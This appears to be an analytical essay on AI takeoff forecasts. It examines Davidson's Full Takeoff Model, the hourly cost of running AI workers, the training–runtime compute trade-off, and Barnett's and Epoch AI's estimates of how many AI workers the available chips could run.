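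The same calculation with Cotra's 2020 numbers gave $360 an hour. Davidson's result is 36 times lower because he used the brain estimate without her tenfold increase and assumed that a dollar buys 3.6 times as much computation. He also assumed an optimistic chip speed for running a model, about a third of the A100's advertised peak. That is slightly above the 5–30% that Epoch AI assumed in its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers. At 5% of peak, matching the brain's computation would cost more than $60 an hour.

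Davidson puts the average income worldwide at about $10,000 a year, or roughly $5 an hour for someone who works 2,000 hours. An AI at $10 an hour would cost twice as much as the average worker. It could still undercut people on a large share of tasks, because Davidson's count gives more weight to well-paid work, but his conclusion depends on the price continuing to fall.

One of Davidson's two caveats is that demand could push chip prices back up once AI is adding trillions of dollars to the economy. He hadn't analysed how large this effect might be, but said it would depend on how quickly manufacturers could make more chips.

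The model deliberately leaves out the effect of demand on chip prices. Davidson points out that a buyer with $100 billion to spend on AI chips in 2022 couldn't have found enough to buy, because Nvidia's data-centre sales were only about $10 billion a year. Much of the extra money would have raised prices without producing more chips. He therefore treats growth in spending as growth in the number of chips, and growth in FLOP per dollar as improvement in each chip. This is sensible for estimating how much compute exists, but it means "FLOP per dollar" in the model isn't a market price. Davidson says he is confused about whether this makes the predictions unrealistic.

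As in the earlier example of 100,000 AI workers, employers would bid up the rent only until the AI cost as much as a person, so scarcity seems a fairly mild problem for his argument. Badly paid tasks would not be automated until more chips were available, but the condition that there be enough compute to replace every worker already allows for some of that delay.

The other caveat is that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run and become cheap only later. This could happen if a developer reached the necessary ability early by letting a weaker model think for much longer. This caveat weakens the argument more, because the price of a brain's worth of computation is a poor guide to the cost of running an AI that uses a thousand times as much. Davidson accepts that in this case it would be more meaningful to track when automating a task becomes profitable than when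 AI can first do it.

### The model's own figure gives $167

The $10 calculation uses a much lower runtime requirement than the simulation. In the simulation, AGI with 2020 algorithms needs about 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to replace one worker. Davidson's figure allows for AIs being better motivated than people and needing no sleep or leisure. At $1 an hour for every 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that much compute costs $167 an hour.

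Even $167 is too low to compare with an hourly wage, because a factor of three in the allowance comes from AIs working around the clock, and their owner has to pay for the extra hours of computing. Without that factor, the requirement is 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and an hour of human-equivalent work costs $500.

The $10 figure fits the easier tasks. Davidson's central estimate is that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as his figure for the brain, and that AGI needs a hundred times as much before the allowance. His argument is therefore about right for the start of takeoff but far too optimistic for the end, if chips and algorithms don't improve.

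In Davidson's simulations, ten years before full automation, FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.1 years and software efficiency every 2.9 years. The table applies those rates to the whole period from 2023 to 2043 and assumes that chip rents fall at the same rate as FLOP per dollar rises.

| Runtime requirement | Cost per hour at the A100 price | 2043, cheaper chips only | 2043, better algorithms too |
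|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $10 | 11 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Model's AGI, 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $167 | $1.90 | 1.6 cents |
| Same AGI, per hour of human work, 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $500 | $5.70 | 5 cents |

Davidson's conclusion holds at his median date. Cheaper chips alone would bring the $167 down to $10 by 2036 and the $500 down to $10 by 2041. If better algorithms also reduce running costs, those dates become 2030 and 2032. Costs would probably fall faster than this in the final years, since AI speeds up research in the model. One year before full automation, FLOP per dollar is doubling about every four months, and software efficiency is doubling even faster. Manufacturers would still need time to produce the better chips, but better algorithms can run on existing chips immediately.

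The argument is less secure if AGI arrives early. The model gives a 10% chance that full automation will be possible by about 2030, which is also the date Crox obtained after updating the model's inputs. By then, cheaper chips would have reduced the $500 cost to about $105, still well above a $40 wage. Better algorithms could reduce the cost further, to about $20, but only if they save as much compute in running a model as in training it.

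This matters particularly for Crox's date, which relies on algorithms improving threefold each year. An hour of work would cost about 5 cents in 2030 if all of that progress also applied to running the model, and about $105 if none of it did. Faster algorithmic progress makes the training run affordable sooner in both cases, but it makes the AI cheap enough to use only if it also applies to running the model.

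### Whether the definition already includes a price

Davidson says that his measure ignores cost, but "readily perform" requires the changes to be profitable. A company can't profit from replacing its staff with an AI that costs more than they do. Taken literally, the definition is stricter than price parity, because the savings also have to cover the cost of reorganising the work:

(wage − running cost) × hours replaced > cost of the changes

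Suppose a firm employs 50 people for 2,000 hours a year each at $40 an hour, and switching to AI would cost $1 million. If the AI costs $10 an hour to run, the firm saves $3 million in the first year. At $35 an hour, it saves $500,000 a year and takes two years to recover the switching cost. At $45 an hour, the firm loses money on every hour of work, so no matter how capable the AI is, it cannot readily perform the task.

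In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, one note also says that the model implies AI will do tasks more cheaply than humans, and another describes automation as requiring enough compute to "cheaply replace" the people doing the work. The most natural way to reconcile these statements is that price is a condition in the definition, but Davidson left it out of the calculation and assumed AI would always meet it, because the $10 argument had convinced him.

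The simulation doesn't test this assumption separately. It counts a task as automated once the largest training run is big enough and there is enough runtime compute to replace the workers. Davidson says readers should interpret the training threshold as the amount needed for AI to *readily* perform the task, which in theory includes profitability. But he got his central threshold for AGI, 10³⁶ FLOP, by raising Cotra's median for transformative AI tenfold, because AGI is harder to build. Cotra's figure had no price condition, and Davidson didn't intend the increase to add one.

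Profit enters the simulation at one point, through what workers can earn. When AIs produce slightly more of something than humans used to, the remaining workers can earn more by moving to tasks that AI can't do, and the model treats the original task as fully automated. When this happens depends on how much the AIs produce and what workers could earn elsewhere, not on the rent for the chips.

Adding a price test would change little in a simulation that reaches AGI in 2043, but it could change a lot if AGI arrives around 2030 through a model that reasons for a long time. If that AI costs more than the people it would replace, it doesn't meet Davidson's definition of "readily perform", but the simulation still counts it as able to do the work.

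## The Full Takeoff Model's machinery: running capacity, trade-offs and published sensitivity tests

In Davidson's simulation, running compute limits which tasks AI can take over and then determines how much work the AIs do. It delays full automation very little in the central case, but it matters more if AGI is easy to train, or if developers use extra running compute to make up for a training run that is too small.

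### What each task requires

Davidson gives every task a training requirement, in effective FLOP, and a runtime requirement, in FLOP/s per worker replaced. For the hardest task these are 10³⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. He then lowers the runtime requirement to allow for AIs' advantages over people. *Takeoff speeds report* divides it by six, combining the factor of three for working around the clock with a factor of two for better motivation, which gives the 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s used for ordinary production.

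For research, Davidson divides by 60. An AI that does a thousand years of thinking in one year should make more progress than a thousand people working for a year each, because the people would duplicate some of each other's work. He puts this advantage at about tenfold. He also considered a hundredfold gain for production, because every copy could be as productive as the best one, but he was suspicious of it because an AI may not know the context of the job. Including it would have cut each worker's running cost to a hundredth, so the runtime figure depends heavily on judgements of this kind.

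AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10³² FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of the figure for AGI, but its runtime requirement is a hundredth of AGI's. Davidson gives two reasons why the runtime range is smaller. A model that takes ten times as much compute to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train, because it also needs more data. Some hard tasks also need longer training horizons, which increase training compute but not runtime compute.

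The model's code calculates the other requirements from the top figure and the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. If *u* is the seventh root of that gap, the formulas give:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Formula | Training, FLOP | Runtime per worker, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10³⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50% | top ÷ u⁴ | 5 × 10³³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20% | top ÷ u⁷ | 10³² | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10% | top ÷ u^8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10¹³ |
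| 5% | top ÷ u^9.5 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Easiest task | top ÷ u^10.5 | 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

The code interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale. Smaller AIs do the easier tasks, so replacing everyone takes less compute than running a full AGI for each person's job. If the work were spread evenly over the tasks, the average requirement would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a fifth of the top figure.

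If a forecaster raises the training requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³², the formulas cut the requirement for 5% of tasks to less than a tenth of its previous value, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. This brings forward "wake-up", the point at which AI can do 6% of tasks and investors realise what it is worth, by about two and a half years. Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is reasonable as a rough guess, but he also expected the gap between 1% and 20% to be at least about as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, and the formulas make it much smaller.

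### Sharing out the chips

The simulation keeps track of the world's computing capacity, measured as the FLOP that all existing chips could do in a year if they never stopped:

World FLOP next year = world FLOP this year + (world GDP × share spent on chips × FLOP per dollar)

Largest training run = world FLOP × share used for that run

The largest training run used a tiny share of the world's compute when Davidson wrote. The largest publicly known run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the world's discrete GPUs could perform perhaps 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. After wake-up, he lets this share rise to a maximum of about 10%, which could mean using 30% of the world's chips for four months. That leaves most of the year's compute available for running AIs. Davidson expects about 10% of world compute to go to AIs doing software research, because demand for better algorithms would be very high.

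The simulation counts running compute as effective compute too, so better algorithms immediately increase the number of AI workers. Davidson notes that a new algorithm could reduce the compute needed for training but not for running, though for simplicity he mostly treats the two as improving together. The lowest running costs calculated earlier from his figures also depend on that assumption.

### What AI workers add to output

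*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, physical capital, effective compute and the level of automation. Davidson's report explains them with simplified versions:

Software research = L^(1−f) × C^f

Hardware research = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f)

Goods and services = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

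L is the number of human workers, C is the effective compute used to run AIs, K is physical capital, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has taken over. The AIs contribute nothing when f is 0 and have completely replaced the human workers when f is 1. Each equation omits a constant.

The full simulation uses a form that allows for bottlenecks, known as constant elasticity of substitution:

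Output = (sum over tasks of share × input^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that plenty of work on one task can't fully make up for too little on another. Davidson explained in answer to readers' questions that once AI automates a task, output on it rises a lot, so the task becomes less important to production.

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks done by 10,000 software researchers, who all move to the other half. With ρ at −0.5, Davidson's central value for research, total research input grows as follows.

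| AI workers available | Simplified version | Version with bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 20 times | 6.6 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 8 times |

A tenfold increase in the runtime requirement would reduce a million AI workers to 100,000. This reduction cuts research input by two-thirds in the simplified version, but by less than a third with bottlenecks, because the human half of the work already limits output. An error in the runtime requirement therefore matters less during partial automation than it does once AI can do all the tasks. The bottleneck then disappears, and the same reduction in AI workers cuts research to about a tenth.

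### When there are too few chips to run the AIs

Written as formulas, the simulation's two conditions for automating a task are:

Largest training run ≥ training requirement for the task

Compute available for running AIs on the task ≥ workers to replace × runtime requirement

With Davidson's central figures, the second condition is easy to meet by the time anyone trains AGI. Running one AI worker for a year at 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 10³⁶ FLOP for training AGI would run about two trillion AI workers for a year, hundreds of times the number of people to replace.

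If training AGI took only 10³⁰ FLOP, the same amount of compute would run about two million AI workers. Even if the training run used a tenth of the world's computing that year, all the world's chips could run only about 20 million. There are 3 billion jobs to fill, so the world would have AGI but be far from full automation. Under these assumptions, chips would stop limiting automation if training required about 10³² FLOP, or somewhat less if small AIs did the easy tasks.

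Low training requirements also make AGI arrive early, so the runs with the shortest timelines are the most likely to run short of chips. Research is less exposed to a shortage because it employs far fewer people. Davidson tentatively estimates that a shortage would hold up hardware research only if training requirements were below about 10³¹ FLOP.

The model starts with 1.6 million people doing software research in 2022, which Davidson says is 10 to 100 times the real number. He left the error in because a lack of training compute is nearly always what delays automation. In the second condition, overstating the number of researchers tenfold has the same effect as overstating the runtime requirement tenfold. His reason for leaving the error in therefore suggests that a runtime requirement ten times too high wouldn't often delay the automation of research either.

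### Making up for a small training run

The two conditions treat training and running compute as separate hurdles, but the simulation can also allow for the training–runtime trade-off. One simple way to write it is:

Extra running compute = (training compute required ÷ training compute used)^k

The exponent k determines how much extra running compute is needed to make up for a smaller training run. If k is 1, a training run a thousand times too small needs a thousand times as much compute per worker afterwards. If k is 1.5, it needs about 30,000 times as much. If the training run is too small, no amount of running compute can make up for it. For example, generating a million answers doesn't help if none of them is right, or if nobody can tell which one is.

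Davidson thought the evidence supported trading at least a few orders of magnitude, and that in theory the trade might continue more or less indefinitely. An anonymous reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* disagreed about the theory, having worked through a version in which the trade stopped working after about three orders of magnitude. The reviewer also objected that the draft had the trade-off switched off by default, arguing that the results were very sensitive to it and that developers were likely to use it. Davidson seems to have accepted this, since the online version includes the trade-off by default, though users can remove it.

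Six months after Davidson's report, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023) provided more systematic evidence. It examined five techniques, including pruning a trained model and sampling many answers. For the techniques it studied in most depth, it estimated the range over which a developer could save one kind of compute while using less than six times as much of the other. That range grew with scale for some techniques and shrank for others. Epoch AI later summarised the results as a rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude, but warned that the savings vary too much between techniques and domains to give a precise figure. A trade of three orders of magnitude would therefore probably require several techniques that still work when combined.

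Reasoning models have since made it routine to trade training compute for running compute. The exchange in MIRI's example was close to one-for-one, though tokens are an imperfect measure of running compute because a smaller model uses less compute per token. The example is a single comparison on one test of science questions and covers only one order of magnitude, so it provides little evidence on whether a model trained with a thousandth of the necessary compute could do a scientist's job if it ran for long enough.

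The reviewer had a more basic doubt about treating longer reasoning as an exchange. The reviewer saw chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, as a qualitative advance that the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency would miss, and wouldn't have been shocked if some trick of this kind led to full automation within a few years. That hasn't happened, but longer reasoning did make models much more capable, so the reviewer was right to worry about it.

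### The price of gaining five years

Davidson estimated that abundant runtime compute could shorten timelines by about five years. The effect should be strongest in software research, which has few workers to replace and a lot of chips. If 10% of the world's compute runs AIs for 1.6 million research jobs and the rest covers 3 billion other jobs, each research job gets about 200 times as much compute as each of the others. In Davidson's report, this surplus lets AI automate software research much earlier, which speeds up everything else.

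In one of Davidson's worked examples, effective training compute roughly triples every year, so arriving those five years early would mean training with about 1/240 of the compute. If training compute trades one-for-one against running compute, each worker would then need about 240 times as much compute to run.

The AI might be too expensive to use. An hour of human-equivalent work, which cost $500 in the earlier calculation from Davidson's figures, would cost about $17 by 2038 with cheaper chips alone, or 50 cents if better algorithms also reduced running costs. A 240-fold increase would raise those figures to about $4,200 and $120, both well above a $40 hourly wage. The simulation would still count the work as automated if there were enough chips.

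Requiring price parity would reduce the gain but probably not eliminate it. Each year of waiting makes chips cheaper and allows a larger training run, which needs less compensation. The cost would take about eight months to fall from $120 to $40, and about three and a half years to fall from $4,200 to $40. These estimates ignore the faster progress that AI research would bring and apply only to the hardest tasks.

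Employers might never want such a model. If fitting AI into a business is already expensive, they may buy only systems that are cheap to run, even when a costlier one would work. A laboratory automating its own research has more reason to pay because researchers earn high salaries. In Davidson's figures, research AIs are also ten times cheaper per unit of work than AIs in ordinary production. The trade-off therefore seems a better reason to expect early automation of AI research than of most other work.

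### Ten thousand simulations

Epoch AI ran the 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations behind Davidson's headline results. Its published code, the *Full Takeoff Model*, uses Davidson's aggressive, central and conservative values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each input, and some inputs can vary together. Full automation became possible before 2100 in 89% of the runs.

| Percentile | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AGI year | AI could automate 100% of tasks |
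|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2024.8 | 2025.2 | 2025.7 |
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.1 | 2029.6 |
| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.2 | 2032.7 |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.2 | 2043.3 |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.6 | 2070.3 |

The dates in the first row have already passed without AGI or full automation. Up to the 20th percentile, full automation comes about half a year after AGI, but by the median the difference is only 0.1 years. One would expect this if chips for running AIs are scarce mainly when AGI is easy to train.

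But these differences are not typical delays, because each column is sorted separately. The run that gives the 10th-percentile AGI year need not be the one that gives the 10th-percentile automation year. For example, the medians for 20% and 100% of tasks are five years apart, yet the median time between the two milestones within a run is 2.9 years. The table therefore doesn't directly measure the usual wait for enough chips after AGI is trained.

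At the 80th percentile, full automation comes before AGI. If it came after AGI in every run, it would also come later at every percentile, so some runs must reach full automation first.

In some simulations, full automation comes before the "AGI year". Davidson's verbal definitions make that impossible, since AI can't automate every task before it can do every task. This probably happens because the "AGI year" marks when a training run reaches the full training requirement, while the trade-off lets less heavily trained AIs do the work sooner by using spare running compute. In those simulations, the AIs have all the abilities of AGI but need more compute to run than the model's standard figure.

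*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, another page on the model's website, gives slightly different results, with a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years in runs that reach AGI before 2100. The site doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may come from different versions of the model or its inputs. A two-year difference is small compared with the four decades between the 10th and 80th percentiles.

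### Changing one input at a time

Epoch AI also published a parameter-importance analysis, which ranks the inputs by how much the length of takeoff changes when one input moves from its aggressive to its conservative value and the others stay at their central values. Davidson considers the training requirement for AGI the most important uncertain input, followed by the gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI. He also estimates that doubling the returns to software research would bring AGI forward by about three years.

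Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the online version, calls this analysis "superficial". The reviewer explained that changing one input at a time can mislead, because an input may have little effect when the others are at their central values and a large effect when they are not. The reviewer therefore asked for each input's average effect across many settings of the others, and for tests of inputs in pairs.

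If training takes 10³⁶ FLOP, raising the runtime requirement tenfold still leaves more than enough chips for full automation, so the requirement would look unimportant. With a training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, the same increase turns a moderate chip shortage into a severe one. When the trade-off between training and running compute is switched on, the runtime requirement also matters at high training requirements, because it determines how much spare running compute there is to trade. A low ranking in the sensitivity analysis is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can ignore the runtime requirement, especially in short timelines.

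### Further criticisms

The reviewer thought the report was close to the best anyone could do with this approach, but compared it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. Several criticisms concerned the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks, where a larger gap would mean a slower takeoff. Davidson had drawn evidence from how quickly AI improved within one field, such as Go. The reviewer objected that a machine can pass the best humans at Go while remaining useless at other jobs, so the gap should depend on differences between fields. Some of Davidson's figures were also lower limits, and averaging them with the rest made the gap look too small.

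Another criticism pointed towards faster progress. Davidson multiplies hardware by software efficiency, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at any scale. The reviewer cited an experiment in which transformers, the design behind modern language models, gained a larger advantage over an older design as training compute grew. Extending that pattern from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make one such improvement about 150 times more valuable than Davidson's method suggests, and three would multiply to a factor of several million. This extrapolates a trend from small models over twelve orders of magnitude. The experiment also measured training, so it doesn't show that running costs would fall by as much.

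Davidson acknowledged that the simulation leaves out adoption delays, and said that omitting the cost of data also felt like a significant limitation. The reviewer was particularly concerned about leaving out delays in simulations where software improves faster and faster, because even a fixed delay in using each improvement would eventually limit the acceleration. To check the whole model, the reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with the next ten years of AI progress, but conceded that Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit that decade.

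## Fleet-size estimates: how many AI workers the available chips could run

In most of Davidson's simulations, the world has enough chips to replace all human workers by the time AI can do all their work. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2023 that there would be too few chips if human-level AI arrived within a few years. He estimated that even with the right software, the world could run only about 10 million AI workers, compared with the 3 billion people they would have to replace.

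Forecasters have since repeated this division with other chips and runtime requirements, and their answers range from about 100,000 AI workers to nearly 2 billion. Even for the same chips, the count can differ more than thirtyfold depending on whether the forecaster bases the runtime requirement on the human brain or on the size of a model.

### Ten million workers for three billion jobs

Barnett wanted to forecast widespread automation because he found AGI too vague a target. It isn't clear whether an AGI has to outperform everyone, the top tenth of people or an average person, and a collection of narrow programs might transform the economy before any single system qualified. He therefore defined transformative AI by its effects, dating its arrival to the first year in which world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or fewer than a billion people remain alive. The last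 condition covers a catastrophe that kills most people without an economic boom.

Growth of 30% a year takes a very large number of AI workers. In the growth models Barnett used, more workers also produce more ideas, which everyone can use, so doubling both workers and equipment more than doubles output. An AI workforce can grow as fast as factories make chips, while human populations grow slowly. Barnett calculated that even without new ideas, growth would exceed 30% a year if the world invested about 45% of its output in computing hardware, at a price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

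This estimate assumes that an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain. At Barnett's price for compute, an hour of work would cost $9, close to Davidson's figure of $10.

To estimate how many such workers the world could run in 2023, Barnett started from Nvidia's data-centre sales, then about $15 billion a year. He concluded from their past growth that the world's AI hardware was worth less than $75 billion at H100 prices. At $30,000 each, $75 billion would buy 2.5 million H100s. He assumed each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²² FLOP/s, enough for 10 million workers. Replacing 3 billion people would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, 300 times that total.

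Barnett raised his count of AI workers by one or two orders of magnitude to allow for an AI that never sleeps and is as productive as the best human workers. This still gave only 100 million to 1 billion workers. A chip factory takes about three years to build, and businesses would need time to adopt the technology. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI within four years at about 1%.

He later guessed that an H100's true speed was less than half of what he had assumed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the chip's specification as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic. Correcting his overestimate cuts the fleet to about 5 million AI workers, before allowing for the time chips spend waiting for data.

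The brain figure could also be too high. If a worker needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range, the original 10²² FLOP/s would run a billion workers, and a tenfold productivity advantage would let them replace everyone. Barnett's argument makes a sudden transformation in 2023 look unlikely, but hardware limits alone can't rule one out.

### Where Barnett's date comes from

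The main calculation of Barnett's date doesn't include running compute. It uses an interactive model from Epoch AI which, like Bio Anchors, estimates when the training compute will be affordable. The fleet-size argument is a separate reason to assign a lower probability to the earliest years.

Barnett estimated the training requirement partly with a method he called the Direct Approach. It assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the AI must be at least as competent as they are. The method then uses measurements of how language models improve with scale to estimate how much training would make the difference undetectable over a text as long as a scientific paper. Barnett estimated that this would take less than about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He treated this figure as an upper limit because imitating people may be an inefficient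 way to build a capable AI. His own estimate centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

He expected transformative AI within 15 years if nothing delayed it. After allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong, he gave a median of 2045 and a 47% chance before 2043. The most likely single year was 2029, much earlier than the median, because the distribution had a long tail.

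### How many AIs it takes to automate AI research

Thomas Larsen and Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that AI could become dangerous or transformative without 3 billion AI workers. Automating AI research might be enough. One of them estimated that there are probably under 100,000 machine-learning researchers, so Barnett's 10 million AIs would outnumber them a hundred to one. If those AIs improved the algorithms, the same chips could run more and better researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. The shortage of chips for the wider economy would then matter much less.

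The same comment compared Barnett's forecast with an aggressive set of runs of the Full Takeoff Model, which gave about a 28% chance of transformative AI before 2030, compared with 2% in Barnett's chart. Barnett replied that the model left out regulation, wars and other delays, and that robots were still unimpressive although most of the world's work has a physical component. He told another reader that his argument was about deployment. He thought it at least somewhat likely that someone would train something close to AGI within four years, but expected fine-tuning, safety testing and deployment to take another 1.5 to 4 years.

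None of these replies disputes that research needs a much smaller fleet. Barnett raised his probability for the years before 2030 to 5% in response to the criticism. He later raised it to 18%, but said this second change was mostly due to how the charting tool drew the curve.

Barnett gives a better answer in the original essay, arguing that compute limits AI progress more than talent does. Researchers need chips for experiments, and running 10 million AI researchers on every chip in the world would leave none for that. Phil Trammell adds, in a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well they can divide, coordinate and combine their work. But a laboratory could set aside most of its chips for experiments and still run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, so the objection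 seems right about fleet size, and three billion workers is the wrong threshold for a forecast about AI research.

### Counting copies from the training run

The brain isn't the only way to estimate what a worker needs. A developer that has just finished training a model has a large cluster of chips available, and the size of the training run gives some indication of the size of the model. Davidson credits Finnveden with help on the following calculation:

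Training FLOP = 3 × h × k × m × p²

FLOP per forward pass = k × p

Here p is the number of parameters, and k, set at 1.5, is the number of FLOP per parameter in a forward pass. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as a forward pass, because it also requires a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The model trains on m tokens per parameter, or m × p tokens in total. The remaining factor, h, is the horizon length from Cotra's formula.

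Davidson applied this to a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, with a horizon of 3 and 20 tokens per parameter:

1. 3 × 3 × 1.5 × 20 = 270, so p² = 10²⁹ ÷ 270 and p ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³.
2. One forward pass takes 1.5 × 1.9 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP.
3. A cluster that finishes the training in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, performs 10²² FLOP/s.
4. At one forward pass per second for each copy, it can run about 350 million copies.

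The cluster in this example has the same computing power that Barnett estimated for the whole world. He calculated that this could run 10 million AI workers because he assumed each would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 35 times as much as a model of this size uses at one pass per second.

For a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 2 × 10²⁵ estimated for GPT-4, Davidson used a horizon of 1.5 and a more realistic ten tokens per second. The model then has 470 billion parameters, and its training cluster can process about 4.2 million tokens per second, enough to run 420,000 tasks in parallel. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates, quotes a similar figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words per second.

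### What changes the number of copies

Combining the formulas gives the number of copies directly:

Copies = √(3 × h × m × training FLOP ÷ k) ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second)

A hundredfold larger training run gives only ten times as many copies, because the model is also ten times larger. This table changes one assumption at a time in the 10²⁹ FLOP example.

| Change | Copies |
|---|---|
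| None: one token per second, horizon of 3 | 350 million |
| 8.3 tokens per second | 42 million |
| 100 tokens per second | 3.5 million |
| Horizon of 1 | 200 million |
| Horizon of 300 | 3.5 billion |
| 200 training tokens per parameter | 1.1 billion |
| Only a tenth of the parameters active for each token | 1.1 billion |

Token speed matters most because doubling it halves the count, while the other inputs come under a square root. One token per second is slower than people read, so the 350 million figure depends on the assumption that each forward pass does as much as a second of human thought. Barnett made nearly the same assumption when he defended his runtime figure. He expected an AI trained with 10³² FLOP to need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per pass, and guessed that one pass would be fairly similar to one second of human thinking.

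Measurements of later models suggest that a person's work takes many more tokens than that. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or roughly 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. At those rates, the same cluster could do the work of only about 1 to 12 million people at a time. Barnett's estimate of 10 million is near the top of that range, but the agreement is partly coincidental, because a model forty times the size of GPT-4 might need far fewer tokens than GPT-5.

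With a fixed training budget, a longer horizon increases the number of copies because it leaves only enough compute to train a smaller model, which takes less compute to run. The smaller model may not be able to do the job, though. If a forecaster instead fixes the model's size, a hundredfold longer horizon requires a hundred times as much training compute. By the time someone has a cluster large enough for that training, it can also run a hundred times as many copies.

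Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. The table assumes that the developer still trains on 20 tokens for every parameter, active or not. If the training data grows only with the active parameters, the number of copies stays at 350 million, although the model has more parameters and may be more capable. The chips also have to hold all the parameters in memory, including the inactive ones, so memory can limit the number of copies long before computing speed does.

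The calculation also assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, which they usually don't, and that the developer uses only its training cluster. A company whose AI could do any remote job would have a strong incentive to rent more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so in principle there were many more chips to rent. However, rival developers might refuse to give up their chips, and governments might restrict access on security grounds.

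### Seven million digital workers at OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day at realistic efficiency. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for use through other companies' software, the total was 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

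It is much harder to estimate how many of those tokens make up a person's working day. The table shows how the fleet size changes with that estimate. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, gives the runtime requirement each estimate implies for a worker with an eight-hour day.

| How a day's work is measured | Tokens per day | Digital workers | Implied FLOP/s per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
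| Human thinking, at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million | 4 × 10¹² |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low use | 800,000 | 24 million | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, high use | 8 million | 2.4 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Brain estimate | – | 350,000 | 10¹⁵ |

The software tasks come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They are the best evidence here because a person and an AI can be compared on the same work, but they may not represent other jobs. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need if thinking were counted in tokens. Epoch AI therefore combined the METR figures with the thinking-speed figure. The resulting estimate of 7 million workers implies about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per worker, a twentieth of the brain estimate.

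Epoch AI's figure for the brain method is about 100,000 workers, which it describes as around 500 times smaller than its estimate of 7 million. Its published numbers give a ratio of only about 70. That ratio falls to about 20 if both figures assume the same working day, because the 100,000 run continuously while the 7 million work eight hours a day.

Seven million is about 700 times the number of people at the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. This supports Larsen and Finnveden's objection. By late 2025 a single company had enough chips to run hundreds of AI workers for each person in the field, so the main obstacle to automating its research was the AI's limited ability.

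The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the worldwide total in January 2026. In theory, those chips can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough for 30 million of Barnett's brain-sized workers. If they all ran GPT-5 the way OpenAI's chips did, they would support about 220 million digital workers. Both counts are still far below 3 billion.

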